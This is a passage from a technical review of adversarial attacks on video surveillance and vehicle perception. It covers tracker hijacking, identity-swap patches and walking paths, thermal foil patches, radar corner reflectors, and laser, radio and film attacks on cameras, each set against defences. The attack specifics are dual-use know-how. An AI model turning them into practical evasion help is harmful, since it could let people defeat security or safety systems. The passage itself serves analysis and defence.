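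The prediction lets the tracker keep a track through missed detections. Suppose a car's box is 40 pixels long and moves 4 pixels to the right in each frame. If the detector misses the car for three frames and finds it in the fourth, the car has moved 16 pixels. Its new box has an IoU of only 0.43 with its last known box, but overlaps the predicted box almost completely. Some trackers also compare appearance, using a neural network that summarises how each person looks as a list of numbers.

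*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recommended setting for video at 30 frames a second, in which the tracker starts a track after detections in 6 frames and deletes it after 60 frames without one. A hiding attack must therefore cause 60 misses in a row to erase an object that already has a track. Jia and colleagues calculate that this requires a success rate of over 98 per cent per frame, since one failure in 60 preserves the track, and no attack they knew of came close to that rate.

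### The 3.3-second estimate

Zhang and colleagues at RAND made a similar argument about a vehicle carrying a patch. Even if the patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, a detector running on 30 frames a second would find the vehicle in

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames per second,

or once every 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 seconds on average. They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in that time, so linking the detections would be easy on an empty desert road and much harder in traffic, where several cars could match.

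The estimate also assumes that the tracker uses isolated detections. Many trackers ignore them, because a single box is often a false alarm. Suppose instead that a track needs at least three detections within five frames. With a detection probability of p = 0.01 per frame, the chance for any given five frames is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. A new five-frame window begins with every frame, so the average wait for a track is about an hour and a half. The table gives the same calculations for less successful attacks.

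| Attack success per frame | Average gap between detections | Five-frame windows with three or more detections | Chance that a given 60 frames are all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3 seconds | 0.001% | 55% |
| 90% | 0.33 seconds | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 57% | 0.08 seconds | 37% | practically zero |

The bottom row uses the success rate that Xu and colleagues measured for their T-shirt on film. At that rate, a tracker would pick up the wearer almost at once. A 90 per cent success rate is strong by the standards of the filmed tests, but it would hardly delay a tracker, since the average wait under the three-in-five rule is still less than ten seconds.

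### Do frames fail independently?

All of these figures rest on the assumption that detection in each frame is independent of detection in the others. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption in a note to their estimate, but it is probably wrong. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a car in one will usually miss it in the next.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, make this point about ordinary driving data, with no attack involved. In one of their examples, a detector loses a tracked vehicle for three time steps and then finds it again. The tracker starts out 99.9 per cent sure that the vehicle exists. If the detector misses real vehicles 5 per cent of the time, independently at each step, three misses in a row are very unlikely for a real vehicle, and the tracker's belief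 falls to

(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11.

If misses tend to persist, the same three misses are weak evidence that the vehicle has gone, and the probability that it is still there falls only to 0.875. Motro and Ghosh found that trackers that accounted for persistent failures performed notably better with all three detectors tested.

When an attack's failures cluster in time, the vehicle stays hidden for longer than the estimated 3.3 seconds between detections, but a tracker picks it up much sooner. Suppose the attack still succeeds in 99 per cent of frames, but its failures come in runs averaging five frames, with a four-in-five chance that each detection is followed by another. A run then begins about every 17 seconds. Since 64 per cent of runs last at least three frames, the three-in-five rule produces a track about every 26 seconds, compared with an hour and a half when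 failures are independent. Under the stricter rule of six detections in a row, the average wait falls from about a thousand years to under a minute.

Physical patterns tend to fail over consecutive frames. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt worked much less well when the wearer sat down or turned away, and people usually stay in such a position for many frames. An average success rate doesn't show how long these failures last, so researchers have to run a tracker on the footage to find out whether the person evaded tracking.

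Tracking also helps less when there are fewer frames. If a system analyses only one frame per second to save computing power, an attack that prevents detection in 99 per cent of frames leaves an average of 100 seconds between detections. A satellite that photographs a site once a day gives a tracker almost nothing to link.

The most direct evidence that tracking can defeat an attack that hides an object comes from research on self-driving cars. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed altered stop signs designed for earlier attacks, filmed them from various distances, and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker. The strongest attack hid the sign from the detector it targeted 71 per cent of the time on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles an hour.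 The attacks were least effective at the distances where the car had to start braking, and by then the tracker had always found the sign.

When the same team designed attacks around the car's braking limits and the sizes at which the sign appears as the car approaches, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. Tracking is therefore less reliable against attacks designed with it in mind than against those designed without it. This study also relies on the independence assumption, because the simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range. In addition, an attack only has to hide a stop sign for a few seconds, but it may have to hide someone crossing a guarded yard for minutes.

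### Attacks that break or swap identities

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's predictions. In what Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch on a car makes the detector drop the true box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker matches it to the car's track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. By the time the attack stops, the prediction has drifted too far from the car to match its real box. The tracker keeps the old track, which no longer follows the car, for up to 60 frames, and starts a new one only after 6 new detections of the car.

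On 20 driving clips, altering three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only erased the car succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The tests were entirely digital, with a new patch computed for each frame. In a surveillance system, the car drops out of the tracker's output for a fifth of a second and returns under a new number, so the attack breaks the car's recorded path rather than keeping the car hidden.

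*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) describes another digital attack, which alters video frames so that pedestrians' identities change when their paths cross. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PapMOT*, turned the idea into a printed patch. The detector reports the patch as an extra person, and the tracker may give the wearer's identity to this false box. To make that more likely, the optimisation minimises

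L = average of (w/W + h/H) + 1 − average IoU(P, T),

along with terms that lower the wearer's score and keep the colours smooth. Here w and h are the width and height of the wearer's predicted box, W and H are those of the frame, P is the patch's false box and T is the wearer's box. The IoU term pulls the false box over the real one, where the tracker can confuse them.

Long and colleagues compared the attacks in digital tests on ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, using two standard pedestrian video datasets. The figures are identity switches as a percentage of the maximum possible in their test.

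| Attack | Intended effect | MOT17 | MOT20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' texture | Hide people | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | Hide people | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Tracker hijacking | Pull a track off course | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| Tracklet-Switch | Change identities when people cross | 42.3 | 64.2 |
| PapMOT | Add a false person and change identities | 79.5 | 53.9 |

Patches designed to hide people rarely changed the identities trackers assigned them, but they may still have hidden people, because a person the detector never finds has no identity to switch. PapMOT led on MOT17 partly because it was trained on that collection. On MOT20 it did slightly worse than Tracklet-Switch, which has to edit the video itself. Removing the box term cut PapMOT's figure on MOT17 from 79.5 to 7.2, so that term accounts for nearly all of the effect on identities.

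The physical tests used patches printed on boards 50 centimetres square. In one example, the identity assigned to a pedestrian carrying a patch changed within 30 frames. In another, a stationary patch caused a switch when someone walked behind it. White, black and ordinary picture boards of the same size left the identity unchanged, so covering the body wasn't the cause. These are demonstrations without success rates, and the patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and mostly within 15 degrees of facing it. They also add a person to the system's output, which makes them poorly suited to avoiding attention.

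### Swapping identities by walking

Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, needed no pattern at all. Their attacker walks in a way that makes the tracker pass the attacker's identity to a bystander. If person A has track 1 and person B has track 2, and d measures the mismatch between a person's box and a track's prediction, the tracker swaps them when

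d(A, 2) + d(B, 1) < d(A, 1) + d(B, 2).

Most trackers predict that people will keep moving at a steady speed. If an attacker abruptly changes speed close to someone else, the tracker's predicted position for the attacker ends up near the other person. Swapping the two identities then gives a smaller total mismatch between predicted and detected positions, so the tracker swaps them. The detector works correctly throughout, so hardening it against patches would not help.

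In a simulated rooftop-camera scene, software that steered the attacker's steps caused a swap in all 100 runs against SORT, a tracker whose workings were fully available to the software. The same paths succeeded in 74 to 93 per cent of runs against five other trackers. But the simulator supplied perfect bounding boxes and gave both people the same appearance. Wang and colleagues then filmed volunteers from a real rooftop as they performed simplified movements without a computer's help. The table compares how often the attacks succeeded with how often identity errors occurred when two people crossed paths normally.

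| Tracker | Compares appearance? | Similar clothes: attack / normal | Different clothes: attack / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 30% / 8% | 32.5% / 6% |
| ByteTrack | No | 40% / 12% | 30% / 8% |
| OC-SORT | No | 27.5% / 6% | 32.5% / 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 45% / 14% | 22.5% / 10% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 6.5% / 4% | 5% / 2% |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The attack works on some trackers but barely affects others. Comparing appearance helped when the two people dressed differently, but Deep OC-SORT's results show that it isn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues think StrongSORT, the slowest of the six trackers, may resist the attack because its Kalman filter adapts to how reliable each detection seems.

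Swapping two people's tracking numbers can do more harm than a missed detection. An operator who follows a suspect by number would end up watching a bystander, perhaps without noticing, although both people would still be visible in the video.

Some newer trackers carry a learned description of each object, called a query, from one frame to the next instead of matching boxes. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates the stored queries, so trackers without the matching step are still vulnerable.

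### Why printed colours rarely affect a thermal camera

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. It works in complete darkness. The total radiation leaving an opaque surface is approximately

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴,

where T is the surface's temperature, Tₛ is the temperature of its surroundings (both in kelvin) and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface radiates. The second term is radiation from the surroundings that the surface reflects.

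Colour doesn't appear in this equation, and most inks and fabrics have a high emissivity whatever their colour, so a red square and a blue square on the same shirt look alike to a thermal camera. The exception is strong sunlight, which heats dark areas more than light ones. A pattern meant to fool a thermal camera therefore has to change the surface's temperature or its emissivity.

Bare metal has a low emissivity, so it mostly reflects the surroundings. For small temperature differences, two patches at the same temperature appear to differ by roughly

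(difference in emissivity) × (T − Tₛ).

If clothing is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings and two materials differ in emissivity by 0.32, the camera shows a difference of about 3 degrees. The contrast shrinks as the surroundings warm up, and disappears when they reach the temperature of the clothing.

### From light bulbs to switchable patches

Early thermal attacks used arrays of small bulbs to create warm spots on a person. Later designs included warm or cold stickers and clothing with insulating blocks arranged like a QR code. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *AdvDyn* that heat spreads and blurs the pattern, and that bulbs need wiring and batteries. Fine stripes and grids also disappear at a distance because thermal cameras have low resolution.

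The AdvDyn patch, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is a grid of 48 cells that are either low-emissivity or at the wearer's normal thermal brightness. It is optimised to make the detector's internal features for the person, the numbers it computes before drawing any boxes, more like those of the background and less like those of an ordinary person. In digital tests the patch hid people from YOLOv5 in 81 per cent of cases, and Chen and colleagues report a success rate 41 points higher than for a plain black square of the same size. The patch succeeded in only 24 per cent of cases against YOLOv8, a newer detector.

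For the physical tests, they built patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape and filmed people wearing them. They used a score threshold of 0.3, lower than in Xu and colleagues' T-shirt tests, which makes hiding harder. Indoors, the patch hid the wearer in 98 per cent of frames at 2 metres and 90 per cent at 8 metres. Outdoor results depended heavily on the background, so they designed separate patterns for vegetation and city streets. They also built a version with 24 cells whose emissivity changes electrically, so the wearer could switch between the two patterns.

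| Patch | Indoors | Vegetation | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94.5% | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Foil, vegetation pattern | 93.3% | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Foil, city pattern | 93.7% | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable, vegetation pattern | not reported | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable, city pattern | not reported | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Choosing the right pattern for the background made a large difference, so a wearer who moved from woodland into a street would benefit from switching patterns. But the switchable device did worse than foil when each used the right pattern, perhaps because it has half as many cells. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55 per cent for the switching patches outdoors, but the highest rate for the device in the paper's results is 82.35 per cent.

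The physical results include no plain foil patch of the same size, so they don't show how much the design contributed. Chen and colleagues didn't run a tracker. At the device's best rate, a detector would find the wearer in about 18 per cent of frames. If detections were independent from frame to frame, about 4 per cent of five-frame windows would contain three detections, and a tracker would start tracking the wearer within seconds.

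### Patterns for visible and thermal cameras together

A foil patch that hides someone from a thermal camera may not work on an ordinary one, and a printed T-shirt that fools an ordinary camera may not work on a thermal one. To defeat a system that uses both, the attacker needs one object that works in both images, even though one records colour and the other infrared radiation. One solution is to optimise the outline of a patch and make it from a material that stands out in both images, so that both cameras pick up its shape.

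Outline patches of this kind did poorly in the only direct comparison available. In Chen and colleagues' digital thermal test, a unified visible-thermal patch succeeded in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for AdvDyn. The test measured only the thermal half of the task, and Chen and colleagues developed AdvDyn themselves, but the result suggests that a shape that has to work against two cameras is somewhat less effective against each.

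Dela Cruz and colleagues review more recent patches and clothing designed for both kinds of camera, including clothing with a thermal pattern that the wearer can activate. Such clothing could look normal at a checkpoint and be activated later, so testing it while inactive would miss the threat. They consider this work evidence that attacks on both kinds of camera are feasible, but they give no success rates.

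### Radar images and corner reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from aircraft and satellites. The radar sends out pulses as it moves, and software combines the echoes from many positions into an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would give. SAR works at night and can make images through some vegetation. Metal objects with right angles usually look bright, and smooth surfaces that reflect the pulses away look dark. A pattern printed on a car roof would have almost no effect on the image.

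An attacker can change a radar image with a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send pulses straight back to the radar. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can return as strong an echo as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. The echo appears as a bright spot in the image, which can hide nearby objects.

They tested the idea in simulation. They trained a RetinaNet detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, using an existing collection of radar images in which small pictures of vehicles sit on larger backgrounds. They then added simulated reflections.

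| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Reflectors placed at random elsewhere in the scene had no effect, so the fall to 32 per cent came from bright spots on the vehicles. Retraining removed almost all of the effect, but only for a centred reflector like those in the training images. An attacker could move the reflectors or use larger ones, and Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors would cover a vehicle completely. They still consider reflectors a poor tactic, because a bright spot gives an operator reason to send a camera for a closer look.

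This is closer to jamming than to an adversarial pattern, since it doesn't depend on the detector's weights. Researchers have also computed adversarial changes to radar images. Zhang and colleagues cite successful attacks from 2021 and 2022 on networks that classify small radar pictures of vehicles, but both were entirely digital. In a real scene, an attacker would have to produce the same changes with reflectors or transmitters. Transmitters can add false objects to a radar image, but these would fool people as well as software, so an attacker with such equipment would have little reason to target only the detector.

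### When a second sensor exposes the attack

Systems can combine sensors at different stages. In early fusion, one network processes the images from several sensors together. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule combines their results. Late fusion makes the effect of an attack easier to calculate. Suppose a system has an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar, each of which finds a vehicle 90 per cent of the time. An attack lowers that rate to 10 per cent for any sensor it deceives. Each sensor also reports a vehicle in 1 per cent of empty scenes, and all errors are independent.

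| Rule for an alert | Found, no sensor deceived | Found, one deceived | Found, two deceived | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 3% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |

If any one of the three sensors can raise an alert, the attacker has to deceive all of them, but the operator gets a hundred times as many false alarms as with a majority vote. If all three must agree, deceiving one is enough to hide the vehicle. A majority vote withstands an attack on one sensor fairly well but fails when a single garment or cover deceives both cameras.

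A vote also discards useful information. If the thermal camera shows a person and the ordinary camera beside it shows nobody, the disagreement is suspicious, and Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using it as a warning. But the cameras can also disagree when there is no attack. A person in deep shade may be visible only to the thermal camera, and a car that has cooled to the temperature of the road may be visible only to the ordinary one. The warning works best in conditions where both sensors normally agree, and it fails if the attack works on both.

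The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is as doubtful for sensors as it is for frames. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, which involved no attack. An Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The vehicle had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

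The Uber vehicle's software seems to have relied on whichever sensor had produced the latest detection. It changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each change erased the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so the system couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path. An attacker could exploit the same flaw with a pattern that changes only an object's label, since every new label would erase the object's earlier movement. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and US accident investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision.

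Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep one shared record of the objects in a scene and match every sensor's detections to it regardless of label. A vehicle that the radar has found then stays in the record when a patch hides it from the camera. Matching detections across sensors also helps against identity swaps. Wang and colleagues point out that a single camera can't measure how far away two overlapping people are, while lidar or a second camera can separate them by depth.

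RAND argued for fusion but never tested a combined system against an attack. Its argument also relied on the observation that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, but there are now patterns that work against both visible and thermal cameras. Radar is still harder to deceive discreetly, but it often can't observe the same place at the same time as an optical sensor. If a radar satellite passes an hour after an optical one, a vehicle that appears in only one of the images may have moved between passes.

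## Can an adversary interfere with the camera itself?

An adversary can corrupt a camera's image without altering the scene, by aiming light, radio waves or sound at the camera or by sticking a film on its lens. The published attacks work from about 10 metres at most, and some only from a few centimetres. Most leave bands, blur or dark frames that a person would notice, so they mainly threaten systems whose footage nobody watches. Many of the tests used driving scenes or cameras on a test bench, but several included surveillance cameras.

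| Method | What it changes | Distance tested | Attacker's control | What a viewer would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light on a row-by-row sensor | Light recorded by some rows | Up to about 10 m | Size and number of bands, but not position | Bright bands |
| Pulsed light on a camera that merges exposures | Balance between long and short exposures | 2 to 3 m | Little | Dark or washed-out frames |
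| Radio waves on a CCD sensor | Charge on its way to being measured | 3 to 50 cm | Single pixels, but not position | Specks or faint noise |
| Radio waves on a CMOS sensor | Pixel values, or whole rows in transit | 5 to 20 cm | Spacing of bands | Coloured strips |
| Sound | Position of a moving lens | Under 10 cm | Little | Blur |
| Film on the lens | Light reaching part of the image | Contact | Position, width and colour | A faint tinted strip |
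| Light projected into the lens | Reflections between lens elements | Under 1 m | Some | Flare or a ghost image |

### Stripes from a row-by-row sensor

Most cameras now use a CMOS sensor, a chip that exposes and reads its rows of pixels one after another, usually from top to bottom. This is called a rolling shutter. If a light flashes partway through, only the rows exposed at that moment record it, so the picture shows a bright band. Dimmed LED lamps cause the same banding by accident. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) uses this banding to help a robot work out its location from blinking markers.

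Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, aimed a pulsed laser at the camera to produce these bands deliberately. The number of rows that each flash brightens is roughly

N ≈ (t_exp + t_on) / Δt,

where t_exp is how long each row is exposed, t_on is how long the light stays on, and Δt is the delay between one row and the next. One of their cameras, an Axis dome made for surveillance, starts a new row every 18.5 microseconds. On a cloudy day it exposed each row for about 200 microseconds, so even an instantaneous flash would brighten about 11 of the picture's 1,080 rows.

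The attack works poorly in the dark because the camera lengthens its exposure. At a fiftieth of a second, by the same formula, the same flash would spread over about 1,080 rows, the full height of the picture, so the attacker could brighten the whole image but not draw fine stripes. In strong sunlight, the exposure is so short that a weak light barely registers.

The bands appeared in images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras in the study, including home security cameras and the Axis dome, but not in images from a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once.

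To measure the effect on detection, Köhler and colleagues recorded bands from the Axis camera in a dark enclosure and added them in software to existing videos (50 driving and 25 surveillance). They then ran two detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN. An object counted as hidden if the detector found it in the clean frame but drew no box overlapping it by more than half in the altered one. SSD lost up to 90 per cent of objects and Faster R-CNN up to 65 per cent. The abstract gives a maximum of 75 per cent, and the paper contains no explanation for the difference.

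Many narrow bands hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same total area, so the pattern of the light matters as well as its amount. But both detectors are about a decade old, and the software overlay leaves out the camera's reaction, such as a change of exposure or focus. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which used stripes against a model that reads road signs, they had a negligible effect on the detector that locates the signs.

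The attacker can't see the video, so the bands fall at random heights and can't be aimed at one person. A tracker could often make up for the missed detections. If 65 per cent of detections failed, independently from frame to frame, about a quarter of five-frame windows would still contain the three detections needed to start a track, but if 90 per cent failed, fewer than 1 per cent of windows would.

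Köhler and colleagues call the attack stealthy in the sense that it avoids automatic tamper alarms, though an operator looking at the picture would see the stripes. With the alarm set to give no false positives, a standard measure of change between frames detected every attempt to blind the camera with steady light, but at most 6.55 per cent of the striped frames.

Fixed cameras are easier to aim at than cameras on cars because they stay in one place, but the attacker still needs a clear line of sight. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, lists seven rolling-shutter attacks, five with a range of up to 10 metres and two with a range of under a metre. A range of 10 metres would reach a camera over a doorway, but perhaps not one on a tall mast.

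A global shutter prevents the stripes, but the light can still blind the camera, and replacing installed cameras is expensive. Another proposal in the survey is to have the sensor read its rows in an unpredictable order, so that a flash would leave scattered bright lines instead of a solid band. That should defeat an attacker who relies on timing, but the bands in the 2021 study already fell at random. Narrow bands did the most damage in that study, so scattering them might make things worse unless software then repaired the affected rows.

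Köhler and colleagues also added a small stripe detector to the first layer of an object detector. The stripe detector classified 98.8 to 99.6 per cent of test frames correctly and required almost no extra computation. The test bands came from the same camera as the training bands, so its accuracy on other cameras is unknown.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

A different attack with pulsed light works best at night. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them to record both bright and dark areas, which is called high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. The merging software is designed for light that stays the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulses that reached some exposures more than others, so the software merged images that didn't match.

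Two home surveillance cameras were tested from 2 metres away in dim light. On the onn Indoor Camera, overall brightness hardly changed, but the contrast between a target and its background was 49 per cent lower than under steady light. On the Wyze Battery Cam Pro, 34 per cent of frames were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light of the same strength.

The Wyze result looks more dramatic than it is because it compares pulsed light with steady light. In the example frames, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under pulsed light. An 80 per cent fall from 68.2 leaves 13.6, so a frame as dark as the ordinary unlit scene would already count as extreme darkening. Even so, shining a pulsed lamp at the camera left the picture slightly darker than it was with no added light. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in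 all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the 20 control trials, and a spotlight could draw attention to an intruder.

Domeke and colleagues measured brightness and contrast on these cameras, not how many people a detector would miss. Merging may not be the whole cause, because pulsed light also darkened a camera without HDR. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight.

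Their prototype defence rejects any exposure that disagrees with the others before the merge. It caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, never rejected a clean one, and cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. The tests used reconstructed night scenes because commercial cameras don't give access to the separate exposures. Switching HDR off would avoid the problem but reduce visibility in difficult light. Kühr and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2026 attack, had shown that HDR can also reduce the effect of blinding a camera with steady light.

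### Radio waves and CCD sensors

Light attacks need a line of sight, but radio waves can pass through many barriers. Wires and circuit tracks inside a camera act as unintended antennas, so strong enough radio waves add a voltage to the signal that carries the picture. This alters the picture without changing the scene or the light entering the lens.

Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, showed this on CCD sensors, an older design that survives mainly in scientific, industrial and military equipment. A CCD moves the charge from every pixel to a single measuring circuit, which reads the pixels one at a time. The brightness it records is

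Y = α(C_l + C_m),

where C_l is the charge from light, C_m is the charge the attacker adds and α is the amplification. The attacker can only make pixels brighter, and can't affect one that is already at its maximum.

Because the pixels pass through the circuit one by one, a signal that changes at the same rate can alter individual pixels. The team inserted a conference banner into an otherwise dark image, and a commercial text-recognition service read it correctly. But without access to the video, an attacker can't choose where the injected picture appears or control its colours.

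In a more practical test, the researchers injected random noise while software read barcodes. With suitable exposure and amplification, the software normally read more than 99 per cent of frames, but under attack the rate fell to 1 per cent at the most vulnerable setting. The noise was barely noticeable, so this is one of the few camera attacks a viewer might well miss. However, reading barcodes depends on sharp edges between thin lines, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would affect the detection of people or vehicles.

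The antenna was 3 centimetres away in most tests. The equipment used had a maximum range of about half a metre, although a stronger signal or a directional antenna would reach farther. Both CCD cameras were vulnerable, one of them a circuit-board camera of the kind found in older CCTV systems. Two CMOS cameras, including the Axis dome, were unaffected.

### Radio waves and CMOS sensors

Later work found ways to disturb CMOS cameras too. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) interfered with the image as it travelled from the sensor to the processor. This can destroy whole rows of data. Raw rows normally alternate between two colour patterns, so when a row is missing, the software that reconstructs the picture assigns the wrong colours and leaves vivid strips. The team made only a preliminary study of whether an attacker could target particular objects.

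In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced translucent red, green and blue bands without losing any image rows. They think the signal acts directly on the pixels. They used a small bench camera to film 93 street scenes on a screen, with the antenna about 5 centimetres from the camera's cable. The table gives the share of labelled objects that each detector found.

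| Detector | Normal image | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv10 | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| YOLO11 | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |

The YOLO models missed between 20% and 30% of the objects they had previously detected, while Faster R-CNN missed almost none. The YOLO models were the smallest of their versions and the Faster R-CNN model was large, so size may explain the difference as much as design. Systems that analyse video inside the camera are more likely to use small models. Anyone watching the video would see the coloured bands, and the models could still detect most objects behind them.

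Distance is the main obstacle to using this against a mounted camera. When members of the same group repeated such attacks for a 2026 study of how to detect them, the visible effect was gone at 20 centimetres. The study mentions attacks from 10 metres, but the work it cites for them interfered with electric-car charging, not cameras. Under ideal conditions, doubling the distance takes four times the power, so moving from 5 centimetres to 10 metres would take about 40,000 times as much, although this rule is only approximate so close to an antenna. The exposed cable on the bench was also probably an easier target than wiring inside a closed metal housing.

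### Shielding and the dark-pixel detector

Shielding is the obvious protection, but a camera has to let in light. A fine metal mesh in front of the sensor lowers picture quality, and an enclosure traps heat, which adds noise to CCD images. Cameras that meet the usual standards for electromagnetic interference have still been vulnerable, because those standards cover accidental interference, not deliberate attacks.

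Köhler and colleagues suggest taking extremely short exposures at random moments. These frames should be nearly black, so any picture in them must come from interference. The method needs only software, but it loses frames and may fail in bright sunlight. They also consider adding a duplicate sensor that receives no light, which would roughly double the sensor's size and cost.

Many sensors already contain something similar. Along the edge are pixels with a permanent cover, which the camera uses to measure its own noise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, use them as an alarm. Light can't change these pixels, so a sudden rise in their values points to interference. If the alarm threshold is θ and an attack raises the values by δ, the chance that r affected rows all stay below the threshold is

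P = [N(θ − δ)]^r,

where N(x) is the chance that ordinary noise stays below x. Suppose a weak attack has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice in any one row. If it affects 100 rows, its chance of escaping in all of them is about 0.003 per cent, assuming the rows behave independently.

On four CMOS sensors, the method scored between 0.980 and 0.996, where 1 means perfect separation of attacked and normal frames and 0.5 means guessing. With the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, the error rate was 0.9 to 4.2 per cent. Checking a frame took 0.000135 seconds on a small hobby computer, about 0.4 per cent of the time available at 30 frames a second. A neural network was slightly more accurate but took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, too slow for live video on such a device.

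The default sensor's error rate of 2.7 per cent would still produce a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, so a real system would have to wait for several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the chance of an attack escaping notice for a full second is practically zero, but they treat the 30 frames in that second as independent, the same doubtful assumption as in the estimates for trackers.

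The test also imitated the covered pixels by placing opaque material over the sensor, because most manufacturers don't let users read the real ones. Existing surveillance cameras would therefore need new firmware from the manufacturer. The alarm signals an attack but doesn't restore the picture.

### Sound, films and flare

Some cameras move a lens to focus or to cancel out shaking. Sound can vibrate the lens or the motion sensor that guides it, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs a still scene. Kühr and colleagues list two acoustic attacks, both with a range under 10 centimetres, and give both their lowest risk rating. A viewer would notice the blur but might blame wind or poor focus. In surveillance, this matters mostly for cameras that zoom or sit on swaying poles. A camera bolted to a wall has little need for stabilisation, so its owner can choose a model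 without it or switch it off.

An attacker must reach the camera to put a film on its lens, but the film needs no power and stays in place. In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues put a single translucent strip on a phone's lens and recorded road signs from 4 to 12 metres away. In two indoor tests, YOLOv5 missed or mislabelled the signs in 78 and 96 per cent of frames. The paper reports the outdoor figure as 83 per cent in its text but 88 per cent in a table.

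The design of the strip may matter little. In digital tests with the widest and most opaque strips, the search succeeded after little more than one attempt on average, so almost any strip of that width and opacity would have worked. Colour made hardly any difference. The study has no control with an ordinary strip of the same size. It also counts a wrong label as a success, and a wrong label is easier to cause when the detector must choose between dozens of similar signs than when it must recognise a person.

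Tiliwalidi and colleagues describe the faintest strips as nearly invisible without careful inspection. But a fixed camera's background hardly changes, so software could compare the current view with an older one and find a tinted strip that never moves.

Light projected into a lens can also reflect between its glass elements and form a ghost image. Kühr and colleagues put the range of one such attack at under a metre and consider its effect controllable. They rate an infrared blinding attack as more serious because it works from up to 10 metres away with light that people near the camera can't see. Cameras that use infrared at night can't simply filter out this light, but the glare would be obvious in the video.

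A second camera covering the same area from another position helps against most of these methods, because a film, a flash or a nearby antenna usually affects only one camera. It helps much less against an adversarial shirt, which is visible to both. Köhler and colleagues warn that when the two cameras' outputs conflict, it may be hard for a system to determine which is correct, and an attacker with enough equipment could disturb both.

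## Can recorded imagery or training data be corrupted?

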